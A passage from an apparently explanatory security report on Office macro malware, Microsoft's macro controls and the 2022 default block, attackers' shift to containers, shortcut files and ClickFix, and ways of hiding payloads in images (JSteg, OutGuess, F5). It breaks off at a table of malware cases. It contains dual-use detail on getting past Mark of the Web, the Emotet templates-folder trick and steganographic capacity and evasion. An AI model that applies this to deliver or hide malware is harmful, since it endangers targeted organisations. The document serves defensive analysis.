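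MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* explains that Office uses the stored p-code if it matches the installed version of Office. Otherwise, Office compiles the source again, and the malicious code disappears. This limits the attack to computers with a matching version, but it can also mislead an analyst whose test computer has a different version and runs only the harmless source.

A scanner that reads only the p-code can also miss malicious macros. NVISO found malicious documents in which the source was intact but the p-code was missing, and these were also more likely to escape antivirus products. A scanner needs to examine both copies, and it can treat a mismatch between them as a warning sign.

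### What Cohen proved about virus detection

Better knowledge of file formats can close many of these gaps, but no scanner can be right about every possible program. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this by contradiction. Suppose that a program called D could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it was a virus, meaning whether it would infect other programs. Someone could then write a program that asks D about itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

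- If D's answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If D's answer is "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus.

D is wrong in both cases, so a program that is always right cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

Much detection is still possible despite this result. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, though for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. Evans adds in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could be right nearly all the time. It could also avoid missing any viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, but useful products have to accept some errors of both kinds.

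The proof strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so in theory one could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this method is impractical.

Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about whether watching a program's behaviour would help. Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable. A compiler, which turns source code into programs, may legitimately write a new version of itself, and whether this spreads a virus depends on the code it was given. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor could not recognise and block malicious actions perfectly. But Evans assumes that someone has defined those actions precisely, and Cohen's compiler example shows how hard that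 is. A monitor does have the advantage that it only has to recognise a forbidden action when a program attempts it, rather than predict whether the program ever will.

The proof explains little about why scanners missed macro viruses in the 1990s. The cases Bontchev described arose from undocumented formats, copying errors and Microsoft's translator, none of which involved the paradox in the proof.

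### Watching macros as they run

Attackers used free tools to scramble the source code of their macros, and moved parts of the code into text labels or spreadsheet cells. But however well a macro disguises the name of a program, it must pass the real name to Windows to start that program. In September 2018, Microsoft gave antivirus products a way to observe macros in Office 365 while they were running. Microsoft's *Office VBA + AMSI* (2018) describes how Office does this through the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), a part of Windows 10 that lets any program send data to the installed antivirus product for checking.

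Office keeps a log of a macro's calls to Windows and to other software components, including the actual file names and web addresses used. When the macro calls a function that Microsoft considers risky, such as one that starts another program, Office pauses the macro and sends the log to the antivirus product. If the product classifies the behaviour as malicious, Office stops the macro, notifies the user and closes the application. Because the log records what the macro does, it should expose a malicious macro even if its source code looks harmless.

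In March 2021, Microsoft extended the method to Excel 4.0 macros, a macro language that dates from 1992 and still works in Excel. Criminals, including the groups behind the malware Trickbot and ZLoader, had turned to it after 2018. Each instruction in an Excel 4.0 macro is a formula in a cell, and the macro can jump from one column to another, so a scanner may have to inspect every cell in the workbook. ZLoader's authors placed their formulas far down a sheet so that it looked empty.

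Microsoft attributes the criminals' move away from VBA to the scanning it introduced in 2018, but they found another way to attack through the same program. Neither of Microsoft's announcements gives the share of malicious macros that the scanning catches or the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags.

Office's default settings also exempt macros from this scanning if they are in files from locations the user has marked as trusted or are signed by a trusted publisher, and they exempt all macros if the user has chosen to enable them all. Microsoft warns that scanning can slow macros down, and the setting administrators use to control it applies only to subscription versions of Office. The antivirus product still has to recognise the logged behaviour as malicious, and by then the macro has already started.

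Examining attachments before anyone opens them therefore remains useful. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), a dataset for training and testing detectors of malicious attachments, describes each Excel file by 48 features that a program can compute without opening the file in Excel. They include the randomness of the file's contents, properties of its macro code and links to outside resources. *CIC-Trap4Phish* also extracts text from preview images in workbooks, where an attacker may have put a deceptive message. For Word files, the features include whether the document has macros and how many suspicious words, such as "powershell", appear in them. An attacker can lower the count of suspicious words by scrambling the source, but this may make the file's contents look more random.

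## Consent, signatures and file origin as controls on macros

Office can decide whether to run a macro without relying on a scanner to judge whether it is harmful. It can ask the user, check who signed the macro, or go by the file's type or origin. Microsoft added these rules one after another between 1997 and 2022 and seldom dropped one, so current versions of Office combine them.

### Four rules for deciding whether a macro may run

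| Rule | What Office relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: run the macro if the user agrees | The user's answer to a prompt | An attacker can write the document so that the user agrees |
| Signature: run the macro if a trusted publisher signed it | A digital signature and a list of trusted publishers | A signature shows who signed the macro, not whether it is safe, and many honest macros have none |
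| File type: allow macros only in certain formats | The format of the file | People who need macros still need the format that allows them |
| Origin: block macros in files from the internet | A label that Windows attached when the file arrived | The label can be missing, and the user can remove it |

When Office asks for consent, the user decides whether to run a macro. They may know whether they were expecting an invoice, but they usually can't tell what its macro does. A digital signature moves the decision to the macro's publisher, who signs the macro with a secret key. Office then uses a matching certificate to check that nobody has changed the macro since it was signed. But once a user trusts a certificate, Office runs every macro validly signed with it, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

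A file's type and origin reveal nothing about an individual macro, but software can use them to block macros before the user sees the document. The attacker then has no chance to persuade the user to enable the macro.

### From Word 97's prompt to the administrators' block

Word 97 showed a prompt whenever a document appeared to contain macros. The user could open the document with macros on, open it with them off, or not open it. This was roughly the prompt McNamara had requested in 1994. But one careless answer could remove all later warnings, because the user could turn the prompt off permanently and so could a running macro, as Melissa showed.

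By default, Word 2000, released in 1999, ran signed macros from trusted publishers and disabled unsigned ones without offering the user a choice. Excel 2000 still prompted the user by default. An office that depended on unsigned Word macros had to sign them or lower the security setting, and lowering it was much less work.

Office 2007 introduced separate formats for Word documents that can store macros (.docm) and those that cannot (.docx), and did the same for Excel with .xlsm and .xlsx. Concept's trick of disguising a template as a document fails here because Word won't open a .docm file renamed to .docx. A mail filter can therefore block .docm attachments by extension and allow .docx ones. But Office still opened the old .doc format, which may or may not contain macros, and a .docx document can link to a template on a server, which Word fetches along with its macros.

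Office 2007 also changed what happened to unsigned macros. It disabled them but told the user, who could then turn them on. For documents from strangers, Word in effect relied on the user's consent again rather than on signatures. The macro attacks of the following decade depended on this setting, "Disable all macros with notification", which remained the default until 2022.

Protected View, introduced with Office 2010, was the first default Office setting to rely much on a file's origin. Office opened files from the internet read-only in a sandbox, where macros could not run. If the user clicked "Enable Editing" to leave Protected View, a yellow bar appeared with an "Enable Content" button. Microsoft explains that clicking this second button made the file a "Trusted Document", and its macros ran from then on.

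In March 2016, Microsoft gave administrators a policy for Office 2016 that blocked macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to enable them. Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that the policy was off unless an administrator turned it on. Microsoft says that such policies work only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not in the small-business edition. Organisations without a security team were therefore the least likely to have the protection.

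### "Enable Content"

Macro malware became uncommon during the 2000s. It returned around 2014 with Dridex, which stole bank logins and often arrived in Word or Excel files disguised as invoices. Locky, which encrypted people's files for ransom, followed in February 2016. Some of its documents showed a page of gibberish with an instruction to enable macros if the text looked wrong. Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole bank logins and grew into a service that installed other criminals' malware. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* describes Emotet documents that prompted the reader to enable macros, which then installed the malware.

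These macros did not need to copy themselves, because criminals could mail out as many copies as they liked. The criminals only had to explain away the warning, for example by claiming that the document came from an older version of Word or that its contents were protected until the reader clicked the button.

Attackers still trick readers into enabling active content. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2026) describes a Spanish-language campaign, seen mostly in Central America in early 2026, that sent Excel files about payments. The spreadsheet showed a blurred bank statement and a request to enable active content. Enabling it started a chain of downloads that installed Loda, a program that records keystrokes and gives the attacker control of the computer.

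Consent failed here for reasons that better wording would not have fixed. Office showed its warning next to a document the attacker had written, just when the reader wanted to see what was in it. The warning that macros could be harmful applied equally to the payroll workbook the same reader opened every month. Someone who had clicked "Enable Content" a hundred times without harm had good reason to expect no harm the next time. The attacker also needed only a few of thousands of recipients to agree.

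Requiring consent stopped macros from running without the user's knowledge, as Concept's had, and let careful users refuse. But it gave large organisations little protection, because it failed if anyone accepted a malicious macro even once.

### How Windows records where a file came from

The Mark of the Web is a label that Windows attaches to a file to record that it came from the internet. Browsers and mail programs usually trigger this when the user saves a download or an attachment. The label gives the file's zone as a number: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. Office blocks macros by default in files from the internet zone but not in files from trusted sites.

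Windows stores the label separately from the file's contents. This works only on disks that use NTFS, the standard Windows file system, so a file loses the label when the user copies it to a memory stick in the older FAT32 format. According to Microsoft, a document also has no label if it arrives through the OneDrive synchronisation program or if the user opens it from a SharePoint site with the "Open in Desktop App" option. Anyone who can add files to a folder shared in these ways can give colleagues documents that contain macros but have no label.

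Attackers relied most on container files, which hold other files. They include archives, such as ZIP and RAR files, and disk images, such as ISO files, which Windows opens as if the user had inserted a disc. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, Windows marked the downloaded container, but a document inside could come out unmarked. A disk image has its own file system, which usually can't store the mark. Files from an archive carry the mark only if the program that unpacks them copies it to each file.

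A macro in an unmarked document still needed the user's consent. Putting the document in a container only restored the situation before the block, when Word showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button. That was enough for criminals who had for years relied on users clicking it. Many also dropped the macro and put a program or a shortcut in the container instead.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that the security firm Outflank showed in 2020 how container files can bypass the Mark of the Web, two years before Microsoft began using that label to block macros by default.

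Microsoft changed Windows in November 2022 so that files inside a disk image inherit the mark, and fixed a related fault in how Windows handled ZIP archives. The archive program 7-Zip had added an option to copy the mark a few months earlier, but it still lost the mark when one archive contained another. Attackers used this fault against Ukrainian organisations before the developer corrected it in late 2024. Fixing Windows alone was not enough because every program that unpacks files has to pass on the mark correctly.

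### The default block of 2022

Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable Excel 4.0 macros by default, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. Users would see a red bar with a link to more information instead of the "Enable Content" button. The VBA block reached preview users on 12 April.

Microsoft withdrew the default block in early July. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that some customers had complained and that security experts then heavily criticised the reversal. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* says the block resumed on 27 July. Businesses on slower update schedules received it on 11 October 2022 or 10 January 2023. Microsoft Project users did not receive it until August 2024, and Office for the Mac never did.

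When a user opens a marked file with macros, a current subscription version of Office makes its decision in this order:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If a trusted publisher signed the macros, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the file's macros before the change, they run.
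5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

The new rule applies only when none of the older ones has decided whether a macro may run. In Office 2019 and other versions sold for a single payment, Office checks for the user's earlier consent before it checks the administrator's policy, so macros the user has already allowed can still run after the administrator prohibits them.

The user can still override the block by opening the file's properties in Windows and ticking "Unblock", which removes the mark. This is a form of consent, but it takes several steps outside the document, and the red bar does not link directly to that setting. In November 2022, Emotet's operators tried to get around the block by using their documents to instruct readers to copy the file into Office's templates folder and reopen it there. Office trusts that folder by default, so the macros ran without any warning.

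### What Proofpoint counted

Before the block, macros were among the main ways into company networks. IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which found that in early 2022, Word documents with macros and zipped JavaScript files together accounted for 82% of the incidents that looked like the start of a ransomware attack.

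The most widely reported measure of what happened next comes from Proofpoint, an email filtering company. It counted campaigns, meaning groups of related malicious messages that an analyst had examined by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number of campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66%, while the number that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%.

A shortcut, or LNK file, normally opens a program or document when double-clicked, but it can also pass commands to the program. HP found one named Document.doc.lnk, with its icon changed to resemble a document. It looked like an ordinary Word file on computers that hide file extensions, and opening it started a ransomware download. Campaigns using shortcuts grew by 1,675% over the period Proofpoint studied, which suggests that very few campaigns had used them before.

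Counting campaigns keeps one enormous mailing from dominating the result, but it does not measure how many messages arrived or how many computers became infected. The counts are also small enough that a single group could shift the trend. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. Proofpoint attributes a jump in Excel 4.0 macros in March 2022 to the group behind Emotet.

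The fall cannot be mainly the result of Office blocking macros on victims' computers, because Proofpoint's count ends in June 2022 and the lasting rollout of the block to ordinary users began on 27 July. Until then, users could still enable VBA macros with a click, unless they had preview versions or the release that Microsoft withdrew. Computer Weekly nonetheless reports the view of Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo that the new default had been highly effective.

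Proofpoint argues that attackers reacted to the announcements, and its data on individual groups fit this reasonably well. At least ten of the groups it tracked started using shortcuts after February 2022. Of the 15 groups that used ISO files, more than half started after January. Up to seven were therefore using ISO files before Microsoft announced the VBA block, perhaps because of the earlier announcement about Excel 4.0 macros, or because containers also help files get past mail scanners. Criminals also copy one another, so a method that a few groups adopted for some other reason could have spread even without Microsoft's announcements.

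I expect an announcement to have some effect by itself, since a group that makes its living from macros has good reason to test a replacement before the deadline. But Proofpoint's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the fall would have happened without the announcement.

### What attackers use in 2026

Statistics on malicious files rarely count macros separately. Most count Office files, which may contain a macro, an exploit or just a link to a fake login page.

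| Period | Measure | Office files | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | Malware caught on HP customers' computers | 32% | BetaNews |
| October–December 2025 | Threats caught on HP customers' computers | 15% (documents 11%, spreadsheets 4%) | Keypoint Intelligence |
| January–March 2026 | Threats caught on HP customers' computers | 11% (documents 7%, spreadsheets 4%) | HP Wolf Security |
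| April–June 2026 | Malicious email attachments, including phishing | 9% (Word documents only) | Microsoft |

The first figure comes from BetaNews' *Archive files overtake Office docs as a malware delivery method*, which reported that archives had passed Office files for the first time in three years. The second comes from Keypoint Intelligence, and the last from Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). The share of Office files seems to have fallen by about two-thirds in three and a half years, based on HP's three figures, which are the most comparable. HP sampled threats that had evaded other detection tools, so its sample may not be typical of everything attackers send.

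Antipov (2026) gives a higher estimate in *Каждый четвертый вредоносный файл в корпоративных сетях — документ Word или Excel*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. It puts Word and Excel documents at one in four malicious files in corporate networks. This figure also covers Office files in general, not only those with macros. The distinction matters more than it used to because attackers now put QR codes that lead to phishing sites in Word documents, which requires no macro. By June 2026, Word files carried 40% of the QR code attacks that Microsoft detected in email.

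Attackers still use macros. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2025) found them in fake purchase orders sent to Chinese-speaking organisations, and says that attackers were exploiting badly configured systems.

Email attackers have largely moved from installing malware to stealing passwords. In the second quarter of 2026, malware made up 4–6% of the malicious attachments that Microsoft detected, and nearly all the rest were for phishing. In the first quarter, Microsoft found that 78% of email threats relied on links, while malicious attachments accounted for 13% of attacks in February and March. If that 13% share held in the second quarter, attachments with malware made up less than 1% of email attacks.

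The most successful replacement for macros as a way to install malware is ClickFix, in which a web page tricks users into running a command themselves. Microsoft first saw it between March and June 2024 (*Think before you ClickFix*, 2025). One early version arrived as an HTML attachment that displayed a picture of a Word document, an error message and a button marked "How to fix". The button silently copied a command to the clipboard, and the page then told the user how to paste it into a Windows command window. Later pages usually imitate the test that asks visitors to prove they are human. They also direct users to the Run box, which starts programs by name. Microsoft thinks attackers switched to the Run box because the command window warned people who pasted several lines at once.

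ClickFix needs no Office document, so Office's macro settings and the Mark of the Web on an attachment cannot stop it. Netskope's *ClickFix* explains that the technique also avoids defences that look for malicious downloads, because the user starts the command. Microsoft advises training users and disabling the Run box for people who do not need it.

The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) reports that ClickFix accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team identified how an attacker first got in. Palmer's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026) reports that the security firm ReliaQuest also ranks it first. Netskope ranks it first worldwide too, although its latest figure is 31% lower than in the preceding period. Attackers keep varying the lure. Microsoft's *ClickFix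 variant CrashFix deploying Python RAT trojan* (2026) describes a January 2026 version that deliberately crashes the victim's browser and then offers a repair.

Attackers persuade the user the same way they did with "Enable Content", by making something seem broken and having the page explain how to fix it. After Microsoft took the button out of Office, they found another place in Windows where a user's agreement is enough to run code.

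### Displacement or higher costs

Attackers may have responded to the block by switching to other methods and breaking into as many computers as before. Or the block may have made break-ins harder, so that attackers now break into fewer computers or need more resources for each.

Alternatives to macros appeared quickly, which suggests that the block moved attackers to other methods. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals take shortcuts to attack business PCs* reports that sellers on criminal forums offered tools for making malicious shortcuts, so even unskilled buyers could switch. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* credits the block with a 32% drop in known malware files in email in 2022, to about 506,000. But detections of new or unknown malware rose from 2.5 million to 3.7 million, and the combined total grew by roughly 30%. DeGrazia's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* reports that attackers linked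 to ransomware increasingly use other methods, including ClickFix and deception over Microsoft Teams.

The evidence for higher costs comes mainly from the first year or so. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who had once kept the same routine for long periods but now kept trying new ones, with no method that worked reliably for everyone. Testing takes time and money, which favoured the better-resourced groups. But even Emotet, a large group that sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, struggled. Proofpoint (2023) found that it was active only intermittently and slow to adapt to working without macros.

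Some replacements were also short-lived. Criminals had used macro documents for most of a decade, but IBM recorded large campaigns using attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, only in the first three months of 2023, and very little afterwards. IBM thinks this is probably because Microsoft blocked dangerous file types inside OneNote notebooks in April, though the attackers again seem to have left slightly before the change took effect.

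Attackers plainly moved away from macros, and for a year or two the move seems to have taken extra effort. It is much less clear whether it still does. ClickFix requires more from the victim than one click on a yellow bar, so it ought to catch a smaller share of the people who see the lure. But it accounts for almost half of one large team's cases, so it can't be very hard to profit from.

Counts of campaigns and file types can't settle the question, because macros would decline and other methods would grow under either reading. The useful evidence would be the number of infections per thousand lures sent, before and after the change, and the prices criminals charge one another for access to a company's network. If the block only displaced attackers, neither should have changed much. If it raised their costs, infections per lure should have fallen or access prices should have risen, other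 things being equal.

The staggered rollout allows a partial test of the block. For some months in 2022, some businesses had the block while others on slower update schedules did not, and comparing infection rates in the two groups would show how well it protected the computers that had it. The comparison would not show how far attackers moved to other methods, because an attacker who switches to shortcut files sends them to both groups. Measuring that shift would require counting successful break-ins by all methods over several years, including those that victims never report.

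## Where data can be hidden in an image, and how much fits

Unlike a macro, a payload in an image usually needs a loader to run it. An image file has four main places to hide a payload, which differ greatly in how much they can hold, who might notice the payload, and whether it survives when someone edits or re-saves the image.

### Metadata segments

The ITU committee CCITT issued the JPEG standard in 1992, and ITU still lists it as in force. The standard provides comment segments, as well as application segments that software makers can use as they like (CCITT, 1992).

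Each segment starts with a two-byte number that gives its length, so the length can be at most 65,535 bytes. That includes the two bytes themselves, which leaves up to 65,533 bytes for content. The standard doesn't limit the number of segments, so a payload of a million bytes would fit in 16 of them.

Viewers skip segments they don't use, so data hidden in one doesn't change how the picture looks. A scanner can easily list the segments, but telling whether one is suspicious may be hard. CCITT let each application interpret the bytes in a comment, so there is no rule about what a comment may contain.

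CCITT recommended removing application segments when a file moves between application environments, because programs may define them differently, but many programs keep them. Google's *Motion Photo format*, a specification for photos with a short video attached, notes that most well-behaved editors preserve XMP, a common type of metadata. A payload stored in XMP could therefore survive cropping or brightening.

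### Data after the end marker

Image viewers ignore whatever follows the end-of-image marker, so an attacker can append a file of almost any size, and the only outward sign is the image's larger file size.

A scanner can reliably find the end of the picture. Every marker begins with a byte of value 255, and when that value occurs in the compressed picture data, the encoder adds a zero byte after it, so the picture data can't contain an end marker by accident.

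Many phones put bytes after the end marker, so bytes there are not always suspicious. *Extracting video from motion photos on Linux* (2025) examines a phone photo followed by a 2,106,347-byte video, about 45% of the file. PhotoPrism's *Hybrid Photo/Video Formats* explains that any viewer for the image format can open the picture in such a file but not the video.

A scanner that flagged all appended data would therefore flag many family photos. It could instead check the appended data against the photo's metadata, which must give the video's length. Google's specification allows nothing after the video. An attacker could describe a payload as a video in the metadata, so the scanner should also check that the appended data is a video.

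Editing a picture often removes data appended to it. AndroidPub's *Working with Motion Photos* warns developers that an edited photo will lose its appended video unless their app preserves it. Google's specification mentions files in which an editor has removed the video but left the metadata indicating that there is one.

### The lowest bits of the pixels

BMP and PNG files usually store a colour pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. BMP files are normally uncompressed and PNG compression is lossless, so the viewer gets back exactly the numbers that were saved. An attacker can replace the last binary digit of each number with one bit of a payload. A red value of 200, for example, either stays at 200 or becomes 201.

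A 1200 × 800 picture has 960,000 pixels with three colour values each, or 2,880,000 values in total. At one bit per value, it can hold 360,000 bytes, which is enough for a small program. Using the last two bits of each value would double the capacity to 720,000 bytes, but some values would change by as much as 3.

About half the values already end in the right bit, so a full payload changes about 1.44 million of them, each by one level out of 256. A BMP file stays the same size, but a PNG may grow because encrypted data looks random and so compresses badly.

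The payload survives if someone copies the file or saves it in another lossless format without editing it. It rarely survives conversion to JPEG.

### Why JPEG compression destroys it

JPEG makes files small by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. The usual form of compression has five steps:

1. The encoder converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values per pixel, and often stores the colour values at lower resolution.
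2. It divides each of these three layers into blocks of 8 × 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that they range from −128 to 127.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes the block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The result is 64 numbers, called coefficients, that give the strength of each pattern.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well.
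5. It packs the rounded numbers without further loss. Long runs of zeros get short codes, and so do common values.

The formula for the transform is:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) in the block, and x, y, u and v all run from 0 to 7. Larger values of u and v represent finer patterns. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The first coefficient, F(0,0), is eight times the block's average.

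The transform loses almost no information, and most of the loss comes from rounding. In one block from a real greyscale photo, the first coefficient was 235.6 and its step size was 16. The encoder divides to get 14.7 and rounds it to 15, which a viewer multiplies by 16 to get 240. Of the block's 64 coefficients, 58 rounded to zero, so the encoder could pack the block into 31 bits instead of the original 512.

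The decoded block looks much like the original, but its pixel values are slightly different:

| | First row of the block |
|---|---|
| Before compression | 139, 144, 149, 153, 155, 155, 155, 155 |
| After compression | 144, 146, 149, 152, 154, 156, 156, 156 |

Only the second and third values in this row still have the same last bit. In the whole block, 27 of the 64 last bits match, fewer than the 32 or so that random guessing would get right. A payload in those bits would be unreadable. At very high quality settings the steps are smaller and more bits survive, but even a few wrong bits can ruin a program.

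### Hiding data in the coefficients

According to Upham and Roehrich's *Complete source for jsteg*, people believed this loss made hiding data in a JPEG impossible or at least impractical. Derek Upham's program JSteg avoided the loss by inserting the payload into the coefficients after they were rounded. The packing that follows is lossless, so the payload arrives intact.

JSteg replaces the last bit of each coefficient in turn, skipping those equal to 0 or 1. If it changed a 1 to a 0, the program reading the payload would skip that coefficient like any other zero, and every later bit would be out of position. Changing zeros could also be visible. With a typical table, raising the first coefficient by one step makes each pixel in the block only 2 levels brighter. But the finest pattern has a step size of 99, so raising its coefficient from 0 to 1 would shift some pixels by about 24 levels.

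Upham also tried to keep the payload from standing out. In the notes that Packet Storm (1999) published with the program, Upham explains that JSteg puts no fixed identifying mark at the start of the payload and stores its length in a way that avoids a long, conspicuous run of zeros.

JSteg's weakness was that it changed how often each coefficient value occurred. Values that differ only in their last bit form pairs, such as 2 and 3. Suppose a picture has 12,000 coefficients equal to 2 and 4,000 equal to 3. An encrypted payload has about as many ones as zeros, so hiding one in all 16,000 coefficients would leave about 8,000 with each value. Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann devised a test for such unnaturally even pairs.

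Niels Provos's program OutGuess scattered the payload across the image in an order set by a secret key. This defeated the original test, which looked for continuous distortion starting at the beginning of the image. But *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis* (Provos, 2001) showed that a modified test could still detect the payload by examining a small part of the image at a time.

Provos therefore made OutGuess repair the counts. Whenever it changes a 2 to a 3 to store a payload bit, it tries to change an unused 3 to a 2 elsewhere. It must leave enough coefficients free for these repairs, which limits how much it can hide. If the more common value in a pair occurs *f* times and the rarer one *g* times, the largest share of those coefficients that can carry the payload is 2*g*/(*f* + *g*).

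If 2 occurs 12,000 times and 3 occurs 4,000 times, that share is one half. The payload then uses 6,000 of the 2s and 2,000 of the 3s. About 3,000 of the 2s become 3s and about 1,000 of the 3s become 2s, which leaves 2,000 too many 3s. The 2,000 unused 3s are just enough for OutGuess to restore the original counts by changing them to 2s.

Provos tested the method on 54 photos with a payload of about 14,700 bits. The repairs required about 3,000 extra changes per photo, and the modified test no longer detected the payload. The version with repairs came out in February 2001, according to OutGuess's download page. According to the project page, other statistical tests could detect this version by the end of August, the month Provos presented the paper. In September 2002, the page reported that Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea could detect it reliably.

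Westfeld's program F5 avoids the even pairs by moving a coefficient one step closer to zero instead of replacing its last bit, so a 3 can become a 2 but a 2 never becomes a 3. F5 also scatters its changes and uses a technique called matrix encoding to make fewer of them.

In a simple case, matrix encoding stores two payload bits in the last bits of three coefficients by changing at most one coefficient. The first payload bit is 0 if the first and third coefficients have the same last bit, and 1 if they differ. The second payload bit depends in the same way on the second and third coefficients. If only the first payload bit is wrong, F5 changes the first coefficient. If only the second is wrong, it changes the second coefficient, and if both are wrong, the third.

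F5 can store two payload bits in a group of three coefficients by changing at most one of them. Both bits are already right a quarter of the time, so F5 makes an average of three changes for every eight payload bits, compared with about four for JSteg. Larger groups need fewer changes per payload bit but hold fewer bits per coefficient. With three payload bits in seven coefficients, F5 stores about 3.4 bits per change, but the payload takes up more than twice as many coefficients as it would with JSteg.

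The F5 paper's abstract, reproduced on the page of the Java version, *f5-steganography*, states that F5 withstands visual and statistical attacks. Fridrich and colleagues later detected F5 by estimating the original coefficient counts. Newer methods, such as WOW and UNIWARD, favour textured areas, where changes are harder to detect. Chaganti and colleagues list both among the advanced methods that make hidden data difficult to recognise by known patterns.

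### How much fits in the coefficients

Provos's photos measured 640 × 480 pixels and averaged about 46,000 usable coefficients, ranging from 30,000 to 97,000. At one bit per coefficient, the average photo could hold about 5,750 bytes. OutGuess uses at most half of the coefficients, which lowers the limit to about 2,875 bytes.

A 1200 × 800 JPEG has 3.125 times as many pixels. If the number of usable coefficients grows in proportion, it has about 144,000 and can hold about 18,000 bytes, or 9,000 with OutGuess. The same picture saved as a BMP or PNG can hold 360,000 bytes, 20 to 40 times as much. The JPEG estimate is rough because detailed pictures and higher quality settings leave more nonzero coefficients.

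Relative to file size, a JPEG can hold nearly as much hidden data as an uncompressed picture. Upham found that JSteg needs 8 to 10 bytes of JPEG for each hidden byte, while an uncompressed picture needs 8 if the payload uses one bit per colour value. A JPEG holds less mainly because it is a smaller file. To hide 360,000 bytes with JSteg, an attacker would need a JPEG of about 2.9 to 3.6 million bytes.

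An attacker who wants to evade good statistical tests can hide far less data. In experiments with greyscale JPEGs of moderate quality, the limit was roughly 0.05 bits per nonzero coefficient against the best tests of the time. At that rate, 144,000 coefficients would hold about 900 bytes, enough for a web address and some commands but not for most programs.

| Hiding place | Capacity of a 1200 × 800 picture | Visible to the eye | Visible to a scanner | Survives re-saving |
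|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata segments | 65,533 bytes per segment, with no limit on the number of segments | No | Easy to find, but harder to judge | Often, if the editor copies metadata |
| Appended data | No practical limit | Not in the picture, but the file is larger | Easy to find | Usually not |
| Lowest bits of pixels (BMP, PNG) | 360,000 bytes at one bit per colour value | No | Only with statistical tests | Yes in a lossless format without edits; rarely as JPEG |
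| JPEG coefficients | About 9,000 to 18,000 bytes | No | Only with statistical tests, which often miss small payloads | Usually not, if the program decodes and compresses the picture again |

The places in a JPEG that can hold the most hidden data are also the easiest to search. An attacker who expects nobody to check for data after the end marker has little reason to hide it in the coefficients.

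### Whether appended data counts as steganography

In 2014, the banking malware ZeusVM fetched its list of target banks from a JPEG of a sunset. Its operators had encrypted the list and appended it to the picture. Malwarebytes' *Hiding in plain sight* (2014) called this steganography, which it described as disguising data inside an existing file without damaging it. The Register's *Beware Greeks bearing lists* said that "cynical Reg readers will call this concatenation", or joining pieces of data end to end.

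Specialists also use the word "steganography" in different ways. The *f5-steganography* page distinguishes F5, which "really hides" data inside the image itself, from programs that use comment fields or the end of the file. The OutGuess page defines steganography as hiding the fact that communication is happening, which could include appending data to a file. Stegdetect, Provos's program for detecting steganography, has also checked for data at the end of JPEG files since January 2002.

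Where data can be hidden in an image, and how much fits, depends on who or what it must be hidden from. A person could miss the data in ZeusVM's picture, but a scanner that checked for bytes after the end of the image would find it. Encrypting the list of banks hid their names, but the scanner could still detect that the file contained extra data.

The bytes after the end marker were a better clue than the unexpectedly large file size, because a scanner can find them without knowing how large the file should be. The Register called the file size the only clue, but Malwarebytes' analyst could see in the raw bytes where the picture ended and the hidden data began. The analyst also found a copy of the original picture on the web and compared the two.

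The choice of word matters because it can lead defenders to use the wrong test. Statistical tests of the pixels or coefficients would have found nothing in ZeusVM's sunset image, because its data was appended to the file, which changes neither. A check for trailing bytes would miss anything hidden with JSteg or F5.

The definition also affects estimates of how common steganography is in malware. An analyst who includes appended data and metadata will count more cases than one who includes only altered pixels and coefficients, and readers may wrongly assume that every case involved subtle changes to the picture. Analysts can avoid both problems by stating where in the file they found the payload.

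## Malware that stored code or data in images

Attackers have used images to carry commands, settings, stolen data and whole programs. In every case below, malware, a macro or a script on the victim's computer had to read the image or, in a few cases, write to it.

The years in the table are those in which researchers described each case, sometimes long after it began.

| Case | Payload | Place in the image file | What used the image on the victim's computer | What the attacker gained |
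|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shady RAT (2011) | Commands | Pixels | Malware already installed | Orders that looked like ordinary web pictures |
| Duqu (2011) | Stolen data | After the end of a JPEG | Malware already installed, which added the data | A way to get data out of the network |
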